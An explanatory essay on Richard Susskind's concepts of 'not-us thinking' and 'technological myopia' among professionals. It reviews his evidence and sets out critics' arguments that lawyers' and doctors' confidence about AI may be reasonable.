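# Richard Susskind on "not-us thinking" and technological myopia among professionals

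## Who Susskind is and where he states the two ideas

Richard Susskind is a British writer and adviser on law and technology. He has worked since the 1980s on how far computers can do what lawyers do, and he later asked the same question about medicine, teaching, accountancy and other professions. He thinks most professionals underestimate artificial intelligence, mainly because of two habits of mind. He calls the first *not-us thinking*, the belief that AI will transform other occupations but not one's own. The second is *technological myopia*, which means judging a technology's long-term potential by the limits of its current version.

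Susskind presents both ideas together in *How to Think About AI* (2025), a short book for general readers. He and his son Daniel Susskind, an economist, had already written about technological myopia in *The Future of the Professions* (2015). The history of not-us thinking is less straightforward. The definition of technological myopia changed between the two books, which affects what Susskind has to show before he can call a sceptic wrong.

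### A career in legal computing

Susskind came to the subject of AI and law in 1981 as a law student in Glasgow. In *Legal informatics* (2010), an extract from his book *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), he recalls that a librarian helped him look for everything in English on the subject and found 26 publications, all of which he ordered. From 1983 to 1986 he wrote a doctorate at Oxford on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to the facts of a case. He wanted to know whether anything in the nature of law stopped a machine from reaching legal conclusions this way.

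His answer was no, with a large reservation. Expert systems could handle problems that lawyers found easy but other people could not solve. But given the AI of the day, he could not see how computers could "at that time, if ever" show the creativity, intuition and common sense that lawyers bring to hard cases. He based this doubt partly on the machines of the time, which is close to what he would later call technological myopia, though he was mainly assessing what a programmer could build in 1986.

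Susskind then built a legal expert system, the Latent Damage System of 1988, with Phillip Capper, who had chaired the Oxford law faculty and written the first book on the governing statute. It covered a notoriously complicated area of English law, the deadline for suing over damage that was hidden at first. Users answered questions, and the program followed their answers through a decision tree with more than two million possible paths. It cut research from hours to minutes, and Capper admitted that it often outperformed him. Susskind describes it as the first commercially available expert system in law.

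Few others followed it onto the market. Susskind gave three reasons in a London lecture with his son, *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?* (Susskind and Susskind, 2017). He said the systems cost a lot to develop, lawyers who charged by the hour had little reason to save hours, and the Web then offered a cheaper way to hand out legal guidance. He therefore explains that wave of AI's failure to change his own profession by money, not bias.

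After the 1980s he turned to more modest office technology and to advising. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, consulting for law firms confirmed his view that they were conservative and hostile to innovation. He chaired a British government advisory panel on public-sector information. From 1998 to 2023 he was technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, according to the biography issued with Susskind's *The Future of Law* (2026). He has therefore observed lawyers and judges closely for most of his working life, usually while arguing for change.

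### What he had noticed by 2008

The long extract from *The End of Lawyers?* uses neither term, but Susskind was already close to both ideas. He describes a 2006 seminar on opening the legal market to outside investors, where most of the delegates came from high-street retailers and banks. He writes that it was rare to hear people discuss legal services as an ordinary market and not "some kind of special case, sacred cow, or no-go zone". He also thought lawyers were wrong to expect the greatest effect on high-volume, low-margin work. Commercial firms, he says, felt that their largest deals and disputes could not be standardised. This is not-us thinking within a single profession, since the expensive lawyers exempted themselves and expected the change to affect the cheaper ones.

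An earlier version of technological myopia appears in the same pages. It seemed to Susskind that many lawyers who had a BlackBerry and used Google as their home page believed the technological revolution was over. He warned them against "walking backwards into the future", a phrase he borrowed. This fault differs slightly from the later one, because these lawyers were extrapolating from the past as much as they were judging a new machine by its defects.

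He had not yet compared lawyers with other professions. Studying only lawyers could show him that they thought they were special, but not that accountants thought the same of themselves.

### The 2015 book and its three biases

The wider project began with people who came up to Richard Susskind after his talks. In the 2017 lecture, his son Daniel said that Richard would speak to an audience of mostly lawyers, and afterwards a doctor, teacher or architect would tell him that the argument applied equally to their profession. Richard gave much the same account to an interviewer, Lippe, in *Richard Susskind Q&A*, where the people who approached him included accountants and consultants. Father and son first discussed this in 2010, when Daniel was working on tax, health and education policy in Downing Street. For the book, they examined eight fields (health, education, divinity, law, journalism,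 management consulting, tax and audit, and architecture) and did around 100 interviews with traditional professionals and with people trying to replace the traditional way of working.

The visitors in this story did the opposite of not-us thinking by volunteering that their own profession was exposed. They were a handful of people interested enough to attend a lecture meant for someone else, so we can learn little from the story about doctors or teachers in general. But it does show that exempting one's own profession is a tendency that some professionals lack.

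The Susskinds describe two futures in the book. In the first, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the second, increasingly capable systems take over that work, either running alone or operated by people quite unlike traditional professionals. The Susskinds expect both to develop in parallel for some time, but they expect the second to prevail in the long run.

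Anyone who makes that argument to professionals will meet disbelief, and the opening chapter closes with a few pages, headed "Some common biases", on where the disbelief comes from. Jackson, in *The Future of the Professions*, a review from October 2016, sets out the three biases that the authors name:

- *Irrational rejectionism* is the dogmatic dismissal of a system of which the sceptic has no direct personal experience.
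- *Technological myopia* is the "tendency to underestimate the potential of tomorrow's applications" because one judges them by the technology that underlies present systems.
- The *AI fallacy* is the mistaken belief that a machine can match experts only by copying how experts think.

Susskind told the legal profession at the Global Law Summit that it suffered from irrational rejectionism, according to Legal Futures' *Consultancy chief challenges Susskind over impact of technology*.

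Not-us thinking is missing from the list. Yet in *Systems vs. Mindsets*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview from June 2025, Susskind said that he and Daniel first noticed it while writing the 2015 book, when they looked at eight professions and found that members of each saw far more scope for AI in the other professions than in their own. Jackson's detailed summary covers the biases, eight objections to the book's argument and three mistakes behind those objections, but not this idea. The nearest thing is a complaint that practitioners and policy makers expect little more than a streamlined version of twentieth-century practice, which is a belief about one's own profession and involves no comparison with others. The case for a 2015 origin therefore rests on Susskind's memory ten years later. His account is plausible, because the book was his first chance to compare several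 professions, but he added the idea to his named biases only afterwards.

### The 2025 version

Susskind discusses not-us thinking and technological myopia, along with irrational rejectionism, in chapter 4 of *How to Think About AI*, titled "Confusions". The previous chapter covers process-thinking and outcome-thinking, his terms for attending to how a result comes about and attending to the result itself. The AI fallacy still appears in the book, and Lyu (2025), in *Richard Susskind*, a review for the Irish Mathematical Society, counts it among the strongest points of the middle chapters.

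Susskind explains not-us thinking by example. In the passage quoted in LLRX's *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, he says doctors readily suggest that AI has great potential in law, accounting and architecture, but instinctively resist its use in health care. Lawyers are confident that audit, journalism and management consulting are "ripe for displacement", but offer "special pleadings" for legal practice and the administration of justice. On the podcast, he described lawyers who can see how AI might apply in other areas of law but not in their own, and added judges, who think of themselves as handling the hardest cases. The ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?* attributes not-us thinking to most people, whatever their job.

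Susskind describes not-us thinking as a pattern of belief, and his description does not imply that the belief is false. He calls the pattern incoherent, and he has a point about the professions as a group. They cannot all be less exposed than the rest, though any one of them could be.

Susskind's account of irrational rejectionism changed only slightly between 2015 and 2025. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site on the psychology of moral decisions, quotes the 2025 text, in which critics dismiss the "relevance, utility, or potential" of systems "without taking the trouble to see them in action". Susskind's example is people who speak badly of ChatGPT but admit, after a little questioning, that they have never used it. His criticism is sharper than in 2015, because he now faults sceptics for not bothering to get experience rather than just for lacking it. This is also the easiest of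 his charges to check, since one can ask critics whether they have used the system.

With technological myopia the change goes deeper. The 2025 definition, again as Ethics Unwrapped quotes it, is a tendency, when evaluating a technology's long-term potential, "to pay excessive attention to the current version and its current limitations". This looks like a paraphrase of the 2015 wording, but it is a different claim:

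| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | underestimates future applications | pays too much attention to the present version |
| What the person judges by | today's enabling technologies | the current version and its limitations |
| Is error part of the definition? | yes | no |

Under the 2015 wording, a myopic person has by definition got the future wrong. Nobody can establish that until the future systems arrive, unless they already know how good those systems will be. A sceptic who judged by current machines and turned out to be right would not count as myopic. The 2025 wording is about what a person focuses on, and "excessive" is a criticism of how they reasoned. Someone may focus too much on this year's faults and still estimate the future accurately, perhaps because progress stalls for reasons they never considered. The newer label is therefore easier to apply at the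 time, but after showing that a lawyer is myopic in this sense, Susskind would still have to show that the lawyer is mistaken.

Ethics Unwrapped reads it in this weaker way. It applies the idea to Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two pairs of writers who regard much of AI as hype. It concludes only that they may be correct now but may not be later.

On the podcast, Susskind again described myopia as judging long-term potential by "today's faults and shortcomings", and he gave a reason to think the faults will pass. With so much effort and investment going into AI, he sees a minimal chance that the market will fail to overcome many of them. This forecast about engineering and money serves the same purpose as the word "underestimate" did in 2015, and it could prove wrong even if everyone uses the definition correctly. He limited the charge of myopia to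 long-term judgments. A lawyer choosing a tool for use this week, he said, is right to ask how often it makes mistakes.

One of the podcast's hosts, Zach Abramowitz, asked whether Susskind had felt any not-us thinking while writing. Susskind said that AI had written none of the book and that using it would have felt like cheating. He put this down to "my romantic vision, my irrational side", since AI would probably have improved the draft. He compared his attitude to the one he criticises in lawyers, but argued that more is at stake in the public resolution of disputes than in books, which readers can take or leave. His attitude differs somewhat from not-us thinking, because he believed AI could help with his work and chose not to use it, whereas the doctors and lawyers in his examples doubt that it is suited to theirs. The two attitudes may be hard for an outsider to tell apart, though,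 since a professional who says "not in my field" could mean either.

### The anniversary edition

Susskind's latest statement is the 30th anniversary edition of *The Future of Law*, which Oxford University Press published in September 2026. The 1996 original, his fourth book after three on early AI and law, argued that technology would transform legal practice and the justice system. In his announcement, reposted in Practice Source's *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind's, THE FUTURE OF LAW*, he says this thesis now looks "rather self-evident and prosaic". The new edition keeps the full original text and adds a commentary on each chapter and an opening essay drawing together 45 years of his thinking.

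In *Susskind*, a news report on the edition, Rose (2026) describes the same two futures as in 2015, now for law alone. In the short term, AI improves traditional practice within the existing business model, and many elite firms privately see it as a way to raise profits without changing their structure. In the long run, people who are not lawyers use it to handle their own legal affairs. Susskind mainly argues against the judgement objection, which many lawyers regard as decisive. This is the claim that AI cannot replace professionals because their work needs human judgement. Susskind allows that criminal law might be an exception, because society may regard human involvement there as important in itself.

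## How Susskind explains the error and what evidence he offers

Susskind thinks professionals misjudge AI because they mistake their way of working for what their clients want. In a passage of *How to Think About AI* that Botsford quotes in *Book review*, he says professionals have put years of education, training and "plain hard graft" into their work, and that their status and often their wealth depend on their craft. A lawyer who has spent decades learning to research, reason and advise will naturally see that work as the service, but the client just wants to avoid a legal problem or get out of one. On a Legal Talk Network podcast in 2025, Susskind warned lawyers not to overestimate how attached clients are to having a human lawyer.

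The lawyer here is process-thinking and the client is outcome-thinking. Susskind also applies the distinction outside the professions. According to LLRX, he introduces it with the diplomat Henry Kissinger, who praised AI highly, and the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought it nearly worthless. Kissinger focused on what the systems produce, and Chomsky on how they work. Chomsky had no clients to lose, so a threatened income can't be the only cause of process-thinking, though he had spent his career studying the nature of language.

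### From a craft to a sense of safety

The reasoning that Susskind attributes to professionals has four steps:

1. The service consists of the way the professional works.
2. A machine could therefore replace the professional only by working in the same way.
3. No machine can do that.
4. So the work is safe.

Susskind is often willing to grant step 3. He attacks step 2, which is the AI fallacy, and step 1, which makes that fallacy tempting. This strengthens his argument, because even if a doctor proves that computers don't think or care as doctors do, Susskind can agree and still deny that medicine is safe from AI. Technological myopia is a separate mistake, made at step 3 when someone says that no machine can do a task because this year's machines do it badly.

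The same account could explain why professionals judge their own profession differently from others. A doctor knows medicine as a process because she practises it, but she encounters law as a client and mostly cares how her case turns out, so she would be a process-thinker about medicine and an outcome-thinker about law. A simpler explanation, that she knows the difficulties of medicine but not those of law, fits equally well.

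*AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* (Susskind, 2018) describes a talk Susskind gave to two thousand neurosurgeons in 2017. He opened by telling them that patients don't really want neurosurgeons, they want health. He granted that neurosurgeons are the best answer available today for some health problems, but predicted that in 50 years or so non-invasive techniques will have taken over and people will probably find it remarkable that anyone used to cut heads open. He was addressing those in the room who saw the future in robotic surgery, because he thought they were wrong to assume that there would still be operations. These surgeons had already accepted that machines would change their own field, so this isn't a clear case of not-us thinking.

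The 2025 book distinguishes *automation*, which makes the present way of working more efficient, from *innovation*, which delivers the same outcome by a new route, and *elimination*, which removes the problem. Botsford retells Susskind's example of elimination, the horse manure that covered city streets in the 1890s. The problem went away because cars replaced the horses, not because anyone built a machine to clear up the manure. In medicine, a surgical robot is automation and a non-invasive treatment is innovation. For elimination, Susskind's 2018 essay offers a thought experiment about a cheap vaccine against all cancers. He thinks nobody would restrict it to protect oncologists, since "it is not the purpose of ill health to keep doctors employed". He is surely right, but the thought experiment assumes that such a replacement exists, and most sceptics doubt that any are coming.

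Professionals who want a more careful answer often break their work into tasks and count the ones that machines can't do. Susskind calls this deeply flawed too, using the court advocate as his example. He agrees that a robot which could argue before a judge is "light years" away. But in an online court, the parties submit evidence and arguments electronically and a human judge decides without hearing oral argument. This removes the advocate's hardest task without a machine having to learn it. Because such a court needs little AI, the example supports outcome-thinking well but is weak evidence for any claim about how capable machines will become.

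His attack on task lists seems to conflict with advice he gave in the same year. In a 2018 paper, also titled *The Future of the Professions*, he and Daniel Susskind tell readers to think "bottom-up" about tasks, because talk of whole jobs makes people imagine a robot turning up one morning at their desk. I think the two can be reconciled, because a list of tasks shows that a job can be divided but describes only how people do the work now. The list can therefore suggest a minimum for what machines might take over, but not a maximum.

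Susskind concedes three limits at the end of the essay. Some ways of working may be valuable in themselves, although he struggles to find examples. A new system may depend on the old one for people or knowledge. What clients want may not be what they need. He calls all three peripheral, but the third is hard to dismiss. A client who wants to sue may need someone to talk him out of it. In such cases, working out which outcome to aim for is part of the service.

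### What problem does judgement solve?

Susskind told Legal Talk Network (2016) that people tend to reply "Yes, but" to this argument. Many add that their work requires empathy, creativity or judgement. He answered that deeply expert people often have little empathy, and that nobody should expect more of machines than of humans. He discusses judgement at greater length because so many professionals base their case on it.

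He thinks "How could a machine ever exercise judgement?" is the wrong question. In the 2018 paper, the Susskinds replace it with two others. The first is what problem judgement solves. Their research suggested that the common answer is uncertainty. When the facts are unclear, the information is ambiguous, or people lack the knowledge to make sense of their situation, they ask someone with experience what to do. The second question is whether a machine could handle uncertainty better than a person. They answer that in many cases it can, because it can draw on far more data.

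Their example is a system from Stanford University that determines from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous, as accurately as leading dermatologists. They say it uses a pattern-recognition algorithm to search 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could expect to see in a lifetime, for similarities with the new photograph. The system reaches its answer without the judgement a dermatologist would use.

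That description is slightly wrong. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* explains that the Stanford team used the images to train a neural network. A trained network applies what it has already learned from old cases to a new one, rather than searching through them. The Susskinds' main point still holds, since nobody wrote down a dermatologist's rules for the machine to follow. But learning from thousands of examples is closer to how a trainee doctor learns to recognize melanoma than their contrast suggests.

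The result was good but narrow. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that the network sorted lesions into three broad classes with 72.1 percent accuracy, compared with 65.8 percent for clinicians. With nine classes, their accuracy was almost equal. According to *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network*, outsiders couldn't reproduce the result because the team didn't release its data.

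Better evidence now exists from ordinary practice. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers three months of urgent referrals to a hospital department in north-west England, which used a different system called DERM. The AI caught 95.3 percent of the cancers and dermatologists caught 88.5 percent, but 46.5 percent of the AI's positive findings were correct, against 62.1 percent of the dermatologists'. This supports Susskind's claim that a machine can handle this sort of uncertainty. It also shows that "the outcome" may be two conflicting outcomes, catching cancers and avoiding false alarms, and someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional cancer caught.

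For lawyers, the closest parallel is Lex Machina, which Susskind and Susskind described in their 2017 lecture. It forecasts the results of patent disputes without applying patent law, using more than 100,000 records of past cases with details such as the judge, the law firms and the size of the claim. Richard Susskind pointed out that clients going to court always ask about their chances of winning, and that lawyers treat this as a legal question when it is a statistical one.

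By September 2026 he was putting the argument more strongly. In the new edition of *The Future of Law*, as Rose reports, he writes that judgement is a human process, and that asking whether AI can exercise it is like asking whether submarines can swim. He says machines can "manifestly and absolutely" handle uncertainty because they were trained on "oceans of data", while humans rely on small stores of personal experience. He concludes that "the judgement objection falls away". He also expects most generative AI systems to need no human supervision by the early 2030s, and expects that keeping a human in the loop will more often make their work worse.

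The 2018 version claimed that machines handle uncertainty better "in many cases", and the examples support that limited claim. Skin lesions and patent suits come in large numbers, and someone eventually learns the right answer. The 2026 version drops the qualification. To answer the objection fully, Susskind would need to show that machines can also deal with cases that have few precedents, or where the client is unsure what to aim for. Modern systems can attempt such cases, which Lex Machina could not, but redefining judgement as a way of handling uncertainty doesn't show how well they perform.

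### What professionals have told him

Susskind's direct evidence for not-us thinking is what professionals have told him about their own work and other people's during his decades of speaking to them. He has probably heard more of these remarks than almost anyone, which gives his account some weight. But he gives no numbers, and people who have just heard a speaker predict the decline of their profession are likely to defend it. To establish not-us thinking, he would also need to compare what the same people say about their own work and about other people's.

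The research for the 2015 book could have supplied that comparison, but it included only about a dozen interviews per field, and not all were with traditional professionals. The Susskinds report trends and examples from this work in their 2017 lecture and 2018 paper, but give no count of how interviewees rated their own field against others. Quartz's *Robots are taking our white collar jobs, too*, a 2015 article on the book, says that lawyers, architects and doctors tend to think their careers are safe. However, it contrasts them with tradesmen and labourers rather than comparing one profession with another.

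Soon after the book came out, Lippe asked Richard Susskind how far lawyers, doctors, clergy and accountants see the other fields as facing similar challenges. Susskind replied that the professions all solve the same basic problem and all seem to be creaking. He didn't say that their members see more scope for change in other professions than in their own. He may have preferred to make another point in a short interview, but if the pattern had stood out in the research, this was an obvious moment to mention it.

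In the same interview he gave a different reason for resistance to change, the difficulty of persuading "a room full of millionaires" that their business model is wrong. The most prosperous firms, he said, believe there will always be enough clients who don't mind the price. That is a belief about the market, and explaining it doesn't require a special theory of how experts think. Some of the millionaires may even expect the change but hope to retire before it arrives, and an observer couldn't tell them from colleagues who don't expect it.

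The endnotes for chapter 4 of *How to Think About AI*, where Susskind discusses not-us thinking, cite no survey of professionals or psychological study of how people judge the risk to their own jobs. They cite a politics podcast, a public lecture on generative AI, the 2015 book, work on how AI systems explain their decisions, books by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus on what computers can't do, and Theodore Levitt's *Marketing Myopia*. Levitt argued that companies fail when they define themselves by their product and forget what the customer needs, an idea close to outcome-thinking. Ethics Unwrapped links not-us thinking to two well-known biases, self-serving bias and loss aversion, but those labels are the reviewers' own. Susskind's explanation may well be right, but he bases it on observation and hasn't tested it.

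### Case studies, email and chess

The 2015 book also offers evidence from hundreds of case studies. In the 2017 lecture, Daniel Susskind said that eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year without traditional lawyers, 52 million of them without any human mediator. He said that 48 million Americans used tax software in 2014 instead of an accountant, and that the Associated Press produced 15 times as many earnings reports once it used algorithms. In 2011 the Catholic Church officially licensed an app that helps people prepare for confession, though the Vatican then had to explain that the app was no substitute for confession itself.

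These cases show that technology had reached every field the Susskinds studied, including some that might have seemed protected. They don't show what anyone in those fields believed, so they aren't direct evidence of either bias. The Susskinds also sought out people who were doing things differently, so we can't infer from their cases how common the change was. Large numbers of users don't always mean that professionals lost work either, since few people would have hired a lawyer over a disappointing eBay purchase.

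The email story does concern what professionals believed. In *The Future of Law* (1996), Susskind predicted that email would become the main way for lawyers and clients to communicate. He said in the 2017 lecture that the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, responded that he should not be allowed to speak in public and was bringing the profession into disrepute. In *Does the Law Society know that there's an internet generation* (The Times, 2010), he had attributed the remark more precisely to "senior figures" in the Society, who felt that he had failed to understand confidentiality.

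He was soon proved right or nearly right. The Law Society issued guidance on email in April 2000, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *E-mail and the Legal Profession*. In its 2002 survey, 92 percent of firms used email for external communication and 77 percent had been asked to by clients, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *The Impact of E-mail and Technology on Productivity and Efficiency* (2004). Email was no longer a disreputable idea, though the survey doesn't show that it was already the main channel.

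This is fair evidence of technological myopia, because the critics judged the future of email by a fault it had at the time. It isn't evidence of not-us thinking unless the same people thought email suitable for accountants. The fault also didn't disappear in the way Susskind now expects AI's faults to. The 2004 article still compares sending an email to sending a postcard. Lawyers adopted email while confidentiality was still a worry, presumably because it was fast and cheap and their clients asked for it. Email also left lawyers doing much the same work as before. Susskind told his 2017 audience that all the technologies he was about to describe were far more likely to catch on than email had been in 1996, but one surprising success is weak evidence that the next technology will succeed.

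In the 1980s Susskind and other builders of expert systems wrongly thought that no computer would beat the world chess champion. Their programs needed rules that an expert could spell out. Great chess players can't explain where their best moves come from, except to talk about intuition and experience, so there seemed to be nothing to program. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. It didn't play as he did, so its programmers didn't need him to explain his moves. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a strong human player considers about 100 in a whole turn.

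Susskind had committed the AI fallacy. He had also shown technological myopia in the 2015 sense, because he failed to foresee how fast processing power would grow. His story shows that even a specialist in AI can reason this way, and he has no obvious reason to invent a story against himself. But he wasn't a chess player defending his livelihood, so the case has no bearing on not-us thinking. Instead, he had spent years on one method of building AI, and he mistook the limits of that method for the limits of machines.

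## The case that professionals' confidence is reasonable

People who work in a field usually judge it better than outsiders do, so doctors and lawyers have some reason to trust their own view of their work. Susskind's knowledge of expert systems misled him about chess, but such cases are less common.

### What insiders know

A lawyer has dealt with witnesses who changed their stories and clients who hid documents. She has seen medicine mostly as a patient, in consultations that ended with a prescription. If she thinks medicine is easier to automate than law, she may be judging law correctly but underestimating how hard medicine is to automate.

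Flood (2026), in *Can AI Take Over the Legal System?*, writes that lawyers call law too open-textured and nuanced to automate, while outside observers see in it information retrieval, data analysis and some documents made from templates. Seymour Trachimovsky, a former general counsel of DuPont Canada, complained that one of Susskind's earlier works showed "little appreciation" of how much indecipherable legislation and regulation governments issue every day. He expected demand for custom legal work to grow. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes him in *Automating the Professions*, a review of the 2015 book in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

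Suppose doctors say that machines could take over 20 percent of medicine and 60 percent of law, and lawyers give the reverse figures. The two groups can't both be right, but their answers don't show which estimates are wrong. If the true figure is 20 percent for both fields, each profession is right about itself and wrong about the other. If it is 60 percent for both, each has underestimated the threat to itself. To show that professionals are wrong about their own work, Susskind needs separate evidence of how much machines can do.

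Some evidence suggests that outsiders are right about law. In 2023 research that Flood summarises, Edward Felten of Princeton and colleagues ranked legal services as the industry most exposed to language models. But they measured how far the technology would affect the work, and left open whether it would replace the people doing it.

Susskind can reply that the insider is committing the AI fallacy. She knows what is hard for people, but different things may be hard for machines.

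This reply works well against a lawyer who argues from the difficulty of legal analysis, but less well against one who knows that outsiders have left something out. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) criticise benchmarks for mostly testing what language models do well and missing the contextual understanding and sustained reasoning that important legal work needs. A practising lawyer is well placed to notice such an omission, but she has to keep checking because the systems keep improving.

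Insiders also disagree with one another. Legal Cheek's *Barrister says that AI will completely destroy the legal profession* (2025) reports on a barrister who expects his own profession to disappear. Sir Geoffrey Vos, as head of civil justice in England and Wales, asked how justice should work once AI can decide civil and criminal cases at least as reliably as humans, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, thinks AI should never displace human judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Pasquale doesn't fit Susskind's pattern either. He defends surgeons, nurses and teachers as firmly as lawyers, so if he is mistaken, the reason isn't not-us thinking.

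### Motives on both sides

Pasquale accuses the Susskinds of repeatedly questioning professionals' motives and competence, and of implying that professionals resist change out of protectionism or fear of technology. A lawyer's wish to keep her job may well lead her to believe it is safe. That is a reason to check her evidence, but the job may still be safe.

People who expect AI to transform everything have motives too. Ethics Unwrapped compares Susskind's three biases with the psychology in two books by AI sceptics. In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that self-interest, conscious or not, drives AI hype. They quote Oren Etzioni, then head of an AI research institute, who in 2018 gave both a commercial and an ethical reason for moving fast. The ethical reason was that people were dying in cars and hospitals and going without lawyers. Bender and Hanna reply that road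 safety and health have not miraculously improved since.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also blame self-interest in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and they list six biases that make the rest of us believe the hype:

- *Automation bias*: relying too much on automated systems.
- *Illusion of explanatory depth*: thinking one understands something complex better than one does.
- *Halo effect*: judging a technology by a few selected examples.
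- *Illusory truth effect*: believing a false claim after hearing it often.
- *Anchoring bias*: giving too much weight to the first thing one hears, such as a company's inflated claim.
- *Quantification bias*: overvaluing numbers compared with context.

Anyone who finds Susskind's examples persuasive may be falling for the halo effect. Ethics Unwrapped illustrates it with buyers who hear that a machine beat a champion at chess or *Jeopardy!* and don't ask whether it can do the job they need done. The Susskinds use both victories as examples. One chess match is enough to expose the AI fallacy, but it is little evidence that a machine could run a law practice. The illusion of explanatory depth could explain why a doctor is sure that AI can do a lawyer's job. If this illusion causes not-us thinking, professionals are misjudging other people's work rather than their own, as the insider argument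 suggests.

Susskind can reply that he uses bias only to explain why professionals disagree with him, and that his forecast rests on case studies and the scale of investment. That is fair, but it means the diagnosis of bias adds no support to the forecast. Lawyers' apparent motives also matter, because a sound objection to AI can look self-serving when a lawyer makes it. In a speech in Sydney, Vos warned that lawyers and judges would damage public confidence if they "appeared protectionist" (Neilson 2026, *Work with the grain*).

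### When the outcome includes a person

Susskind tells professionals to think about outcomes. *AI will not kill all the lawyers*, a barrister's article in Counsel, does so and reaches a different conclusion from his. The barrister uses AI every day and expects it to take over much of conveyancing, probate and document review. But the article argues that clients buy assurance as well as text, and want someone who will tell them the advice is right and answer for it if it is wrong. On this view, law is a "responsibility profession", and a machine can't do its central job while nobody can sue it, cross-examine it or strike it off.

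Pasquale makes a similar point about decisions where values conflict, such as whether to prolong a patient's life or protect its quality. He argues that society shows how much these decisions matter by insisting that a human be "directly responsible" for them. Botsford (2026), in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*, reports that Lord Reed, the President of the UK Supreme Court, called AI in the courts a matter of "public trust".

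However, someone other than a lawyer can answer for a machine's work. Curl and colleagues describe how customers in Missouri sued LegalZoom, which automates legal documents, for practising law without a licence and won compensation in a settlement. The suit was not about bad advice, but it shows that customers can get money from a company that sells automated help. Susskind goes further and argues for a new form of legal personality, so that the law can impose duties on AI systems themselves, as Botsford notes in her review of *How to Think About AI*. Some clients will still want a human being who answers for the advice, but the barrister offers no evidence of how many would pay extra for one.

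Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, also expects people to remain responsible, but he said in a November 2026 speech, reported by Hilborne (2026) in *Sales*, that the same amount of work may require far fewer lawyers. Those left would be an "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges with enough training to question and control what AI produces.

He worries most about how anyone will acquire that skill. Junior lawyers develop judgement by reading 50 cases, or by drafting a note and having a senior colleague criticise it in detail. A firm that gives this work to machines may become more productive this year but have no one able to check them in ten years. Lord Sales suggested that some lawyers may need to do part of their training without AI. He was open to experiments in which AI decides low-value civil disputes, or makes the first decision in planning and welfare cases subject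 to review by a human court, but he said serious criminal cases were "plainly a very different matter".

Susskind's prediction for the early 2030s conflicts with this plan. If a human in the loop usually makes the results worse, Lord Sales's experts would usually do more harm than good, despite years of expensive training. Both men could be partly right, since people who have never done the work themselves may well make it worse when they intervene.

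Susskind's prediction is also about performance, but a judge who doesn't make decisions more accurate may still serve a purpose, because the losing side knows who decided. His exception for criminal law allows for this. For family law, Rose reports, he expects systems that detect and even express emotion to help handle cases sensitively. But better machines can't settle whether the criminal law exception should extend to custody disputes, because that depends on what people value. In 2018 the Susskinds asked whether we would be comfortable with a machine passing a life sentence or turning off life support, and called for public debate. Curl and colleagues describe their belief in human involvement as a normative position, not an empirical claim.

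Accountability gives a lawyer good reason to think there will still be lawyers, but much less reason to think she will be one of them.

### Who decides

If society can choose to keep people in some roles, the future of the professions depends partly on those choices. Janet Abbate, a historian of computing and one of Susskind's harshest reviewers, thinks he neglects them. She reviewed *How to Think About AI* for *Metascience* in 2026 under the title "How not to think of AI". Naughton (2026), in *Abbate on Susskind on AI*, quotes her conclusion that the book is "full of contradictions", both distrustful and admiring of the technology industry. She writes that Susskind urges readers to think about how best to use AI but "leaves little room for human agency". She objects that he never asks them to imagine AI designed differently, or controlled by anything other than giant corporations. In her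 view, regulation is the only human oversight he seriously considers, and he is ambivalent about it.

The Susskinds had answered a similar charge eight years earlier. In their 2018 paper they deny being technological determinists and say that how we use technology in the professions is "very largely in our own hands". They also warn that large technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers of expertise. Richard Susskind had therefore thought about corporate control, but the paper doesn't fully answer Abbate, who was reviewing a later book. Someone can believe that society chooses which tasks to give to machines and still take for granted which machines companies will build. The Critic's *Is the future bright?* (2025) finds a moral duty to regulate AI in that later book, which fits Abbate's description of regulation as its main remedy.

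Lawyers have some power over what happens to them. In one of Flood's scenarios, law societies and governments prohibit or heavily regulate AI legal practice, though he expects commercial pressure and the need for access to justice to undermine this. Curl and colleagues describe what happened when Arizona and Utah relaxed their rules on who may own a law firm, and Utah also let some non-lawyers offer legal services. Lawyers and commerce groups asked both states' supreme courts to restrict the schemes. Arizona's court refused, and the number of authorised providers grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah's court tightened the entry requirements, and the number fell from 39 to 11, so a lawyer there could feel secure largely because of regulation, whatever machines can do.

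### Whether machines create more work

Professionals may also be confident because they expect new technology to bring them more work. Pasquale cites the economist James Bessen on software used to search documents in lawsuits. From the late 1990s, this software grew into a billion-dollar business doing work that paralegals had done, yet the number of paralegals also rose.

Curl and colleagues agree with Susskind that clients want outcomes, but argue that the outcome of a lawsuit depends on having better lawyers than the other side. If AI makes both sides more productive, both may do more work to reach the same result. Contracts can grow in the same way. Merger and acquisition agreements went from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. This is a strong argument that legal outcomes won't automatically become cheaper, but a weaker one that lawyers will keep their jobs, since machines could do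 much of the extra work. It also doesn't apply to work like estate planning, where there is no opponent.

Some reviewers thought the 2015 book was too gloomy about particular professions. Pasquale accuses the Susskinds of cherry-picking from a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. He says they quoted its estimate that only one percent of tax preparation was safe from computers but ignored its low estimates of the risk to surgeons, clergy and teachers. The study put the risk to lawyers at under four percent. These estimates show that the Susskinds were selective, but they are also forecasts, so they don't prove the Susskinds wrong.

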